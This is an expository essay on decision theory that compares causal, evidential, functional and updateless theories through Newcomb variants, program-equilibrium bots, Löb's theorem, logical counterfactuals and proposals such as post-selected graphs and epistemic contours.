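The simplest test is whether two programs have the same source code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma against programs whose code it can read. CliqueBot cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, but a CliqueBot defects against a program that does the same thing but is formatted differently or written in another programming language.

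It would be better to compare what the programs do, but no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. In special cases, programs can still prove enough about each other to cooperate. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving that the other will cooperate.

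Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate itself, so S would be true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, so it can prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate, even if they share no code. According to *Math for AI safety*, researchers have put this kind of reasoning into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

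FairBot doesn't need information about whether its opponent is a copy, but it doesn't take into account what its own choice affects. It cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. A selfish functional agent would defect against that program, because the program's choice doesn't depend on hers.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and omits it whenever ours would show one. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours in another notation. The calculator is physically the same in both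 cases, so FDT's advice seems to depend on how people interpret the display.

A functional theorist can reply that she needs dependence, not sameness. On either reading, anyone who understands both machines can infer one display from the other. A graph with a node for the sum and an arrow to each display works in both cases if it records how each machine writes its answer. The choice of interpretation is also limited. Barnett cites the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a system carries out a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. On this view, no physical system carries out every computation.

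These replies make it less important to decide what counts as a copy. But the agent's choice can also be evidence of things she doesn't influence, such as whether she has the gene that makes people want gum. So she still needs to know which of the things she infers depend on her choice.

### An opponent who copies 80% of the time

Soares and Fallenstein give an example where finding exact copies wouldn't be enough. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects), her averages are:

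Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She should cooperate. If the opponent makes the same choice as her with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. Cooperating is worth more whenever r is above 75%, so the opponent doesn't need to be a near-perfect copy of her.

The calculation assumes a graph in which the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm and on a random factor X:

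agent's act ← output of the algorithm → opponent's act ← X

The 80% figure alone doesn't justify this graph. Suppose 80% of players cooperate and the opponent cooperates with everyone. His choice matches that of 80% of players, but anyone who defects against him gets 3.

The figure can also hold for cooperators and defectors separately without the opponent's choice changing with the output of the agent's computation. Suppose that the opponent knows nothing about the agent, but both grew up in the same town and are influenced by its customs. Among players from such towns, 80% of those who cooperate meet a cooperator, and 80% of those who defect meet a defector. An evidential agent who can't detect the customs' influence on herself again calculates an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so she cooperates. A functional agent should treat the customs like the gene in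 the gum case and defect.

The graph is accurate if the opponent runs the agent's program and then reverses the answer 20% of the time. Many real predictors, however, have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, and they compare it to a calculator that a cosmic ray might disturb. But a disturbed calculator still performs the same calculation, if unreliably, whereas an opponent who relies on a rule of thumb may never run the agent's computation. If the agent's algorithm had a different output, would the rule of thumb have given a different prediction? Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory theory would have to settle this for every algorithm that correlates with the agent's, including those that never refer to it, and they don't have such a theory.

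*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the answer part of the decision problem. Each problem comes with a "dependence function" F, which takes the agent's policy and gives the policies of everyone who predicts or resembles her. If p is the probability that the agent cooperates, then a copy has F(p) = p, and the 80% copier has

F(p) = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

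This makes the problem precise enough to calculate with, but it requires whoever states the problem to supply F. The approach therefore doesn't help an agent who meets a stranger and has to estimate F herself.

### Which way logical arrows point

Physical causes usually come before their effects, which helps a modeller decide which way to draw an arrow. Mathematical facts don't occur at particular times, so timing can't help with arrows between them. Ordinary logic doesn't supply a direction either, since "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A".

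Yudkowsky at first said that one computation depends on another if supposing that the second has a certain output would let us infer something new about the output of the first. Gary Drescher showed in the forum post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* that this definition gives the agent too much control.

Drescher's example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor carries out two computations:

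- D is true if the agent would take only the million on seeing it.
- E is true if a certain digit of π is zero. The digit is so far along that the agent can't work it out, so she gives E a probability of 10%.

The predictor puts the million in the box if and only if exactly one of D and E is true (an "exclusive or"). The agent sees the million. If she takes only that box, then D is true, so E must be false and the digit isn't zero. If she takes both, then D is false, so E must be true and the digit is zero. She can infer the digit from her choice, so by Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on her procedure.

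Suppose she also has a ticket that pays $1 billion if the digit is zero. Nobody can choose the digits of π, yet taking both boxes seems to bring her a winning ticket as well as an extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was the wrong result. The graph he wanted makes the contents of the box a collider, like the fallen front door in the crystal ball case:

output of the procedure → box ← digit of π

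Setting the output now leaves the digit alone. If the agent would take only the million, the box is full 90% of the time, and if she would take both, it is full 10% of the time. Assuming that she takes the $1,000 whenever the other box is empty, the boxes are worth:

One box if full: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The ticket is worth $100 million on average either way, so she should take one box.

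Finding a general rule that produces this graph is harder. Yudkowsky considered building a graph of all mathematics, with arrows from each fact to the facts it makes true. Drescher doubted that such arrows make sense, and asked why anyone who could identify them would need the rest of timeless decision theory.

Yudkowsky preferred to distinguish what the agent proves from what she observes. She knows only from seeing the box, a physical effect of both D and E, that exactly one of them is true. That knowledge should therefore stay in the physical part of the graph, where setting one cause of a collider doesn't change the other.

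Drescher replied that the distinction is unclear. If the agent reads a result on an automatic theorem prover's screen, she could be said to have learned it either by mathematics or by looking. The predictor could also calculate from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box is full, and tell her so while her eyes are closed. She would then be relying on a fact that the predictor had derived mathematically, and could again infer the digit from her choice.

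Yudkowsky next suggested that once a decision has physically affected something, all later effects should count as physical. He applied this to an agent who hears from a reliable predictor that another player, X, will make the same choice as she does. X turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor ran the agent's program, saw that she would defect, and reported the match. On Yudkowsky's rule, she has no reason to cooperate, because cooperating would not change X. If she had instead examined her program and another and proved, without running either, that their outputs must match, she could treat the other output as dependent on hers.

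Other readers disagreed about the paper. One argued that the reason for the match doesn't matter, because if the predictor is right, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Another pointed out that she couldn't choose a digit of π just because a predictor said her answer would match it. The second argument seems stronger, since the paper is as fixed as the digit. But it relies on already knowing what is fixed, and Yudkowsky admitted that the rule for deciding this looked somewhat ad hoc.

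### Inferring the arrows from probabilities

A more recent forum post, *Operationalizing FDT*, tries to find logical arrows the way statisticians look for physical ones. An agent who is uncertain about several logical facts assigns a probability to each combination of them. She can check which facts are independent given others and keep only the graphs that fit what she finds.

If she is already certain of the facts, she has no correlations to examine, because the facts no longer vary together in her beliefs. The post suggests using her beliefs from before she worked the facts out. Alternatively, she could check whether the shortest proofs of two facts share steps, which she can do even if she knows both. A commenter objected that this measure could detect only facts that support each other, because having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

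The probabilities can also fail to determine which way an arrow points, as with Cheryl's bananas and migraines. The post argues that real graphs have so many variables that some pattern of independence will probably distinguish the candidates. If none does, a physical scientist can intervene, but nobody can intervene on arithmetic. The post therefore proposes that the agent start with an intuitive guess at the graph and revise it until its patterns of independence fit the probabilities. This could eliminate many bad graphs, but the agent still has to think of a good one, and the post acknowledges that a proper formal theory wouldn't need the guess.

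Setting a node in a logical graph also raises a problem that rarely comes up in physical graphs. An act's physical effects lie in the future, so the agent hasn't observed them unless she has something like a crystal ball. But Parfit's stranded driver has already observed her rescue, which is downstream of her procedure's output, and she has to forget it before working out the consequences of not paying. Forgetting the rescue is easy enough to define, but it is harder to define what it means to forget a mathematical fact while remembering how it relates to others.

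### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that needs no graph. It treats the whole environment as a program, E(), which computes an outcome. The agent is another program, A(), which computes a policy, and copies or models of A() may occur anywhere inside E(). The procedure is:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome o, go through each policy π and check whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves "if A() = π, then E() = o".
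3. Adopt the first policy for which there is a proof. If there is none, move on to the next outcome.
4. If no outcome on the list yields a proof, adopt the first policy on the list of policies.

The procedure works without anyone specifying where the copies are. If an opponent contains the agent's algorithm written in another programming language, a proof about the outcome has to account for that copy.

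Soares and Fallenstein test the procedure on a case of blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code and a virus that, once released, will cost her and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays her $100 million. She is cautious, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay. The AI loses nothing if she doesn't release the virus, $100 million if she releases it and the AI pays, and $150 million if she releases it and the AI refuses.

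The procedure first looks for a proof that some policy leads to 0. If the AI's policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. If its policy is to refuse, the copy she examines also refuses, and she does nothing. There is a proof of this, so the AI adopts the policy of refusing and loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein think that updateless CDT would pay in this case, because the researcher's copy is physically separate from the AI. Barnett disagrees, because if the AI's policy is its original source code, that code physically influences the copy, and an agent that sets its policy should refuse to pay. So although the example shows that the proof search can find a good policy, it may not show that physical graphs are inadequate.

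No computer could carry out the search in full, because it would have to determine whether any given statement has a proof. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are trying to define the best policy, not write a practical program. The search also requires outcomes that follow with certainty, which is a more serious limitation. Against the 80% copier, for example, one cannot prove that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2. One could write the environment so that it returns the average payoff, but that requires already knowing how the opponent depends on the agent.

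### When the supposition is false

The proof search can also go wrong in very simple cases. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the options Low, Medium and High are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent is a trivial program that always chooses Low. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't choose Medium, and therefore also that "if the program chooses Medium, the outcome is 3". If the search checks Medium before High, it will pick Medium as the best policy.

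This doesn't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If it adopted a policy because of a proof that it would never adopt that policy, it would have done something it provably wouldn't do, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the procedure therefore reliably finds the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. But it still can't determine what would have been best for the program that always chooses Low. They ask how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to talk about what it could have chosen, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

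Barnett argues that FDT has the same problem if its arrows stand for logical consequence. The agent could derive any outcome, including one better than she can really get, from the false supposition that her procedure has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical, because people often reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may be false. Barnett grants this for the sake of argument, and notes that causation also lacks an agreed analysis, which few people consider fatal to CDT. But Barnett would rather have the agent suppose that she had a different decision procedure, since that supposition is false but not contradictory.

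Self-reference can cause trouble even when the agent doesn't know what she will do. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses the Troll Bridge puzzle. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses only because her logic is inconsistent. She has no good reason to expect that, so it seems she should cross.

An agent who acts on proofs doesn't cross the bridge. Let S be "if I cross, the bridge blows up". If S were provable, she would cross only if her logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge, so S would be true. Her logic can prove that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem again, it therefore proves S, so she stays where she is.

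She could avoid this by not treating everything she proves as certain, although an exception for this case alone is hard to justify. She could also use a physical or logical graph in which setting her act to "cross" doesn't change whether her logic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein introduced the proof search to avoid drawing a graph, but in this puzzle a graph is one of the easier ways to get the right answer.

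### A predictor that does worse

Soares and Fallenstein also discuss a game from Vladimir Slepnev in which good predictions are a disadvantage. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The AI uses UDT and can simulate the human perfectly.

The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it is very good at predicting people. She decides to write 9, expecting the AI to predict this and choose its best response. The AI does predict it and writes 1, because writing 0 would get it nothing and any number above 1 would take the total above 10. The AI gets $1 and the human gets $9.

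Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. The result depends on what the AI supposes would happen if it had a different policy. If the human would write 9 regardless, then 1 is the best reply. But she chose 9 because she expected the AI to give in, and she was right about that. If she would have expected an AI with a policy of always writing 5 to stick to it, she would have written 5 herself, and the AI would have got $5. The graph for that case has an arrow from the AI's algorithm to the human's choice:

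AI's number ← AI's algorithm → human's choice

The human has only a rough idea of the algorithm, so the AI faces the same difficulty as an agent whose opponent uses a rule of thumb to predict what the agent will do. The AI can simulate the human in the actual situation, but that doesn't show what the human would have believed about a different algorithm.

### What data each theory needs

MacDermott and colleagues compare decision theories by how an agent could learn what she needs to know. An evidential agent can observe what similar people see, do and get when they face the same problem. Causal agents need the randomised experiments described earlier, which randomise acts for ordinary CDT and decision rules for updateless CDT. For FDT, they say nobody can yet explain how an agent could learn what she needs to know, even in principle.

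| Theory | What the agent has to estimate | How she could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Outcomes given an act | Observe similar agents |
| CDT | Outcomes of setting an act | Randomise acts |
| Updateless CDT | Outcomes of setting a rule | Randomise rules |
| FDT | Outcomes of setting a computation's output | No known method |

A functional agent can still learn a good deal from physical experiments. For example, with the opponents who match 80% of players, researchers can randomly assign the agent's program before an opponent could read it. If the opponent does read it, programs that cooperate will average 1.6 and programs that defect will average 1.4. If the opponent only comes from the same town as the agent, programs that defect will average 1 more than programs that cooperate, because changing the agent's program doesn't change what the opponent does.

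The experiment doesn't help when two programs match without any physical connection, like those of the two students who happened to write the same algorithm. If researchers rewrite the program in one machine, the other machine doesn't change, and a causal theorist will say this is the effect the agent should consider. If they rewrite both, they will find that two cooperating machines do better than two defecting ones, but they had to decide beforehand to change the machines together. They could also have changed one machine and the paper marked "Defect" together, and found that cooperation did better there too. Each experiment correctly measures the effects of its changes, but the results don't show which changes to make together when a computation has a different output.

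*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) compares decision theories by how people would fare if everyone in a population had to follow the same one, perhaps as a result of education. To do this, Sjölander adds a variable to the causal model for the theory that each agent follows. Sjölander also proposes a new theory, on which agents maximise their own estimate of what they personally would get from each act, and proves that it does best by this measure under certain assumptions. Teaching people a new theory is a physical intervention, so researchers could in principle observe its effects. A functional agent instead supposes that her current theory gives a different answer, and teaching cannot change the answer a theory gives.

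## Representing correlation without a logical cause

Nobody knows how an agent could learn what a computation's output influences. A functional agent needs the computation node mainly to keep her choice correlated with her twin's choice, or with a prediction, when she intervenes. Several theorists have looked for a way to keep that correlation without a logical cause.

Causal modellers use a double-headed arrow between two variables to represent a correlation they can't explain. The arrow stands for a common cause that they haven't drawn, so intervening to set the agent's act cuts the arrow, and she defects against her twin as before. A new kind of link has to remain after the intervention, and the modeller then needs a rule for what happens to the variable at the other end.

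### A common effect that is always true

The causes of a collider become correlated once someone learns its value, as the kick and the burglary did when the agent knew that her door would be down. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant uses this fact in *postCDT decision theory using post selected Bayes nets*. He adds a variable that is true when the twins act alike and false otherwise:

agent's act → same ← twin's act

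He then stipulates that "same" is true. A graph with some of its values fixed in this way is "post-selected". To use it, the agent cuts the arrows into her act, sets the act, and only then conditions on the fixed values:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a), same = true) × U(o)

Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates, before the agent takes "same" into account. If she sets her act to "cooperate", the probability that the twin cooperates is

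p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = 1

If she sets her act to "defect", it is 0. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, for any p between 0 and 1. The intervention removes only arrows that point into her act, so it leaves the link to her twin in place, because that link starts with an arrow pointing out of her act.

Garrabrant uses a common effect because ordinary graphs have no loops. If players A and B share one graph, they can't each be downstream of the other. If B is not downstream of A, then A can't influence B's act and should defect. Setting a common ancestor helps only if both players set exactly the same node. Two different programs that predict each other may have no such node, whereas a common effect treats them symmetrically.

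He admits that the idea is philosophically strange, since it would be puzzling to discover a hidden variable that always has the same value even though other events seem to cause it. A commenter on the post suggests treating the new variables as logical facts that depend on their physical instances. The product 678 × 987 would then be an effect of the calculators that display it, and post-selection would represent the fact that arithmetic is consistent, so working calculators can't disagree.

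Opponents who only usually match the agent are harder to model. Suppose "same" is true 80% of the time when the acts match and 20% of the time when they differ, and let p be the prior probability that the opponent cooperates. If p is 50%, he matches the agent 80% of the time whichever act she chooses, so cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. If p is 80%, he matches her 94% of the time if she cooperates but only 50% of the time if she defects. Cooperating is worth 1.88 and defecting 2, so she should defect.

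The modeller can restore the 80% by choosing different probabilities for "same". But she could reproduce any other correlation this way, including the one between chewing gum and having the gene. Intervening cuts that correlation if she represents it with a common cause, but not if she uses a common effect. Garrabrant says he offers no insight into which graph to use.

He also describes a "weird bug (or feature)". The agent cuts the arrows into her own act but not the arrows into her twin's. Her choice therefore becomes evidence about whatever causes her twin's choice. Suppose the agent in the gum case has an identical twin, who shares her genes and always chooses as she does:

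agent chews → same ← twin chews ← gene → abscess

The graph no longer has an arrow from the gene to the agent's own act. But if she chews, so does her twin, and a twin who chews has a 90% chance of carrying the gene. The agent's risk of death is 81% if she chews and 20% if she doesn't, as in the evidential calculation, so she abstains. Without a twin, she would chew, as CDT recommends. If she had two such twins, chewing would raise the probability that she carries the gene to about 99%.

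Garrabrant worries that the theory is just an unmotivated modification of EDT. He also considers a more favorable description, in which it behaves like CDT when an agent has no copies and like EDT when she does. The gum example suggests that this is little advantage, since having a twin doesn't make chewing gum more dangerous.

The commenter also pointed out that postCDT doesn't find the best policy in the cases of transparent boxes and Parfit's stranded driver, where the agent has already seen something that depends on a prediction of her choice. The commenter proposed that the agent choose a table of responses to such observations instead of a single act, which would make her updateless about those observations only. The commenter later added that, taken literally, this works only if her decision is deterministic.

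### Links that an intervention does not cut

The problem with the gum-chewing twins arises because the agent sets one act and infers the other. In CDT with entanglement, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, she sets both. The proposal treats an agent as a function that takes beliefs and a decision problem and returns an act. Two agents are "entangled" over their decisions if they would choose the same act whenever they had the same beliefs. The agent finds every node in her graph that is entangled with her own and chooses the best act for the whole group.

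Setting the group cuts the arrows into every member, so the twin's gum-chewing is no evidence about the gene, and the agent chews. In the prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates if she can prove that her opponent is entangled with her and otherwise defects. If an opponent always does the opposite of what she does, his choice is perfectly correlated with hers, but he isn't in her group, so she would treat his choice as independent of hers.

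The rule gives one answer as long as the groups don't overlap. Under this definition they can't overlap, because if A is entangled with B and B with C, then A is entangled with C. But the definition leads the agent to refuse to pay in a game like the Curious Benefactor. The version of her who loses the coin toss has to decide whether to pay, while the version who wins faces a different situation, so the two are in different groups.

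A stricter definition requires entangled agents to agree about every possible decision. This puts both versions of the agent in one group, so she pays. But two players who reason identically about the prisoner's dilemma are no longer entangled if one likes chocolate and the other hates it. A compromise is to require agreement only about the two decisions in question. But then A can be entangled with B, and B with C, without A being entangled with C, so the rule no longer determines whether setting A's act also sets C's.

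Poellinger (2012), in *Concrete Causation*, works out more detailed rules for a similar kind of link. A "causal knowledge pattern" is a causal graph with additional undirected links, which Poellinger calls epistemic contours. Each link joins two variables whose values correspond one to one, and which nobody can change separately. Unit conversions are a simple case:

heater → temperature in Celsius — temperature in Fahrenheit

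A room's Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures don't cause each other, but setting the room to 68°F also sets it to 20°C. This intervention on the Fahrenheit variable leaves the link between the two variables in place but cuts the arrow from the heater to the Celsius variable. In general, setting one variable in a linked group cuts every arrow into the group.

In Newcomb's problem, the link joins the act to the prediction:

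deliberation → act — prediction → boxes → payoff

act → payoff

Setting the act removes the arrow from the deliberation to the act, and the link carries the new value to the prediction. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Since the link allows no exceptions, the predictor has to be perfect. To represent the usual 99% accuracy, one could suppose that the predictor always foresees the choice but fills the boxes incorrectly 1% of the time. The expected payoffs are then the familiar $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Poellinger applies the same pattern to two prisoners who know that they think alike. Both stay silent and serve one month each, whereas they would serve three months each if both confessed.

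Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, presents the pattern as a reply to Spohn, who also recommends one-boxing, and argues that the pattern is closer to Nozick's story than Spohn's account is. In the earlier work, the objection is that Spohn's common cause adds a predisposition that the story doesn't mention, and the agent's deliberation then only reveals what she was already inclined to do.

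A pattern has to pass a test before it can give reliable answers. The modeller merges each linked group into a single node and checks that the resulting graph has no loops. Newcomb's original problem passes. But if the boxes are transparent, there is also an arrow from the boxes to the act, because the agent sees them before she chooses. Merging the act with the prediction then produces a loop:

act and prediction → boxes → act and prediction

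The pattern therefore cannot be used to choose an act when the boxes are transparent. One could probably repair it by linking the prediction to the agent's decision rule instead of her act, as MacDermott and colleagues do with an arrow.

Arrows that enter a linked group at different points can also conflict. One cause might require a variable to be 0 while another requires a variable linked to it to be 1. Poellinger gives the variables default values, and a cause that departs from its default overrides one that doesn't. If two causes depart from their defaults and disagree, the pattern is useless for that case. According to Poellinger, Pearl doubted that graphs that violate the Markov condition could guide decisions, because one might have to list the effect of every intervention separately. Poellinger's rules avoid the need for such a list, although they don't cover every case.

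It is less clear that an act and a prediction of it belong in a linked group, because, unlike the two temperatures, each can be changed without changing the other. As with Spohn's shadow arrow, pushing the agent's hand towards one box wouldn't change the prediction. And if somebody bribed the predictor to forecast one-boxing, the agent could still take both boxes, yet the link implies that she would take one. Poellinger accepts that the backward-looking causal claims in this pattern would fail if judged as physics, but defends them as an account of how people organise what they know about predictions.

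Poellinger does not link chewing gum to the gene, because in medical cases research can uncover a real common cause, and free deliberation removes that cause's influence on the act. So an agent who uses these patterns chews the gum and takes one box. A causal theorist will reply that research could also uncover what the predictor examined. If that was the agent's brain or code, then the prediction and the act also have a real common cause, and Poellinger's reason for removing the gene's influence seems to apply to it.

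### Conditioning on one's own policy

Each of these links keeps some correlations when the agent intervenes and drops others, and the modeller has to decide which. Garrabrant thinks that causal theories add nothing to EDT and that EDT's problems lie elsewhere. An agent who agrees can keep every correlation by not intervening. If she also wants to act as she would have committed to act in advance, she can use updateless EDT, which conditions on her decision rule but not on what she has seen.

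The agent still needs a variable for her rule, but she doesn't need to know which way any arrow points. For example, the two graphs that fitted Cheryl's record have the same joint probabilities, so someone who only conditions has no reason to choose between them.

This is largely why MacDermott and colleagues think the theory can probably substitute for FDT, including for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. The agent also doesn't have to decide whether she controls a physical event or an algorithm's output. Evidence about what she decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa.

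Updateless EDT and FDT give different recommendations when something influences both the agent's rule and the outcome. For example, if the gene affects which rule people follow about gum, updateless EDT recommends abstaining and FDT recommends chewing.

MacDermott and colleagues give this disagreement little weight because it is doubtful whether such cases are well defined. It is hard to explain how the gene could affect people who follow a decision theory. If they all apply the same theory to the same information, they all make the same choice, whether or not they have the gene. If the gene does make a difference, either it works through something they can take into account, such as a desire, or they aren't following the theory. An agent who calculates her rule from the formula could therefore decide that the statistics describe people who make their choices in a different way from her.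 She would then leave her probability of having the gene at 50% and chew.

This reply works only if she remains uncertain about her own rule while she compares the options. If she becomes certain which rule the formula selects, every other rule has probability zero, and she can't condition on any of them. The answer also depends on what she thinks each option would reveal about her.

Updateless EDT and FDT also disagree in cases that don't seem ill defined, such as the two players shaped by the customs of the same town. FDT recommends defecting, while updateless EDT recommends cooperating unless the agent can detect how the customs have affected her. Upbringing and culture constantly influence people's policies, often without their noticing, so the substitute may be less close than MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

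They note a similar difference with Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Dai intended it to be evidential, but it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion, so they prefer to class it with FDT, as a theory that relies on logical causation.

### Abstract versions of events

Garrabrant has also suggested keeping the arrows but changing what counts as earlier. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts, but one-boxers want to treat the agent's choice as coming first. Putting both orders into one graph produces a loop. Two FairBots also produce a loop, since each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

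His proposal is that an abstract version of an event can come earlier than the detailed event itself. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an abstract model of the agent's choice:

abstract choice → boxes → payoff

abstract choice → detailed act → payoff

With the FairBots, an abstract proof that both will cooperate comes before either program's actual run. Ordinary planning has the same structure, since an agent's rough model of the consequences comes before her act, which comes before the consequences themselves.

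The graph looks much like a functional theorist's, with the abstract choice in place of the computation node. But the level of detail would determine which way the arrows point, and functional theorists have no general rule for that. Garrabrant sees a serious obstacle, however. The exact path of the agent's hand determines whether she took one box, so the abstract variable is a function of the detailed one. This naturally suggests an arrow from the detailed event to the abstract one, which is the opposite of what he wants.

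One could leave out that arrow and keep only a path from the abstract choice to the detailed act. But one could then add a second copy of the abstract choice, downstream of the act. The two copies would always have the same value, so the probabilities couldn't show which belongs before the boxes. Poellinger's undirected links avoid choosing a direction between two descriptions of one event. But the test for loops merges the descriptions into a single node, so the loop returns if the agent can see into the boxes. Garrabrant concludes that Pearl's framework is not ready for variables that are abstract versions of other variables. He leaves open how an agent could learn the new ordering.

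## Judging a graph by truth, payoff and stability

To use any of the graphs and links described so far, someone must decide which correlations an agent should keep when she imagines acting differently. Decision theorists defend their choices in several ways. Causal theorists mostly ask whether a graph correctly describes what an act could change. Evidential and functional theorists point to how much money agents end up with, although they measure it differently. Functional theorists also ask whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its decision theory. Critics of each theory look for single cases where its advice seems absurd.

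### False suppositions

An agent using either graph has to suppose something false. On the physical graph, identical programs can make different choices, and on the logical graph, a program can have an output other than its real one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first supposition is worse because it implies that a perfect predictor would have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that CDT doesn't require anyone to suppose the impossible. When the agent imagines taking one box, he imagines that his decision procedure led him to take it. That could have happened, and a predictor who was very reliable but not infallible could have failed to foresee it. A causal theorist can treat the case of the two programs in a similar way, by supposing that a fault changed the output of one machine. That supposition is false but consistent,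 unless the story rules out faults and mistakes.

The functional agent's supposition is harder to make consistent. Schwarz points out that if she supposes a false output but stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, her beliefs break the rules of probability, because the axioms imply the true output. He also asks whether, if her procedure had a different output in Newcomb's problem, its output would also change when she faces blackmail. If so, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. Like Barnett, he suggests supposing instead that she is a different kind of agent, which isn't contradictory.

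Abram Demski, who defends FDT in comments on MacAskill's critique, agrees that defining these suppositions is a serious problem but doubts that causal theorists can avoid it. If the physical world is a mathematical structure, then supposing that an event had gone differently also means supposing that a mathematical fact was different. He adds that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might more easily learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers.

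Falsehood alone isn't enough reason to reject either graph, and a contradiction is a more serious fault. But causal agents can lose a lot by ignoring what they know about a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular.

A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already written down the city where he will find the man, and his predictions are never wrong. The man can stay, or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. He values survival at $1 million. The more confident he is that he will stay, the better Aleppo looks by CDT, and the reverse. The philosopher James Joyce has a procedure for such cases, which leaves the man 50.05% confident that he will stay, and therefore that Death will be in Damascus. The options then look equally good:

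Stay: 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Flee: 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,500

Somebody offers him, for $1, a coin whose result even Death can't foresee. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of survival, worth $499,500 after the average cost of travel. His causal calculation gives him the same expected value without the coin, so he refuses it, even though he knows that he will die without it. A functional agent would buy it. Schwarz says of a similar case that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT goes wrong. If the man stays and dies, they can still say that he would have lived if he had fled.

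### Why aren't you rich?

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality by offering rational people less money, so ending up poorer doesn't show that they chose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this reply to Lewis and to Gibbard and Harper.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that evidential theorists face the same question, since they take both boxes when both are transparent and usually end up with only $1,000. Greene compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug. The result depends on what the experimenter varies and holds fixed.

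| What the experiment compares | Who relies on it | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, with the prediction held fixed | Causal theorists | Take both | Take both |
| Acts, with the prediction left to vary | Evidential theorists | Take one | Take both |
| Decision theories, with a prediction for each kind of agent | Greene and functional theorists | Take one | Take one |

Greene studies the effects of decision theories instead of acts, and concludes that even someone who cares only about causal effects can favour one-boxing. A causal theorist will answer that a person facing the boxes is choosing an act rather than a decision theory.

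Payoffs also depend on which problems we use for the comparison. If a predictor pays people for following the rule "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet", that rule makes them rich. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. A problem in which someone scans people's brains and punishes those who follow CDT would be unfair. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the predictor responds only to whether someone will take one box, not to why.

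Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) know of no fair problem in which it does worse than a rival, but they have no formal definition of fairness. One difficulty is a game that punishes any player who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while others can win. The game seems unfair to that agent, even though it punishes players only for what they do.

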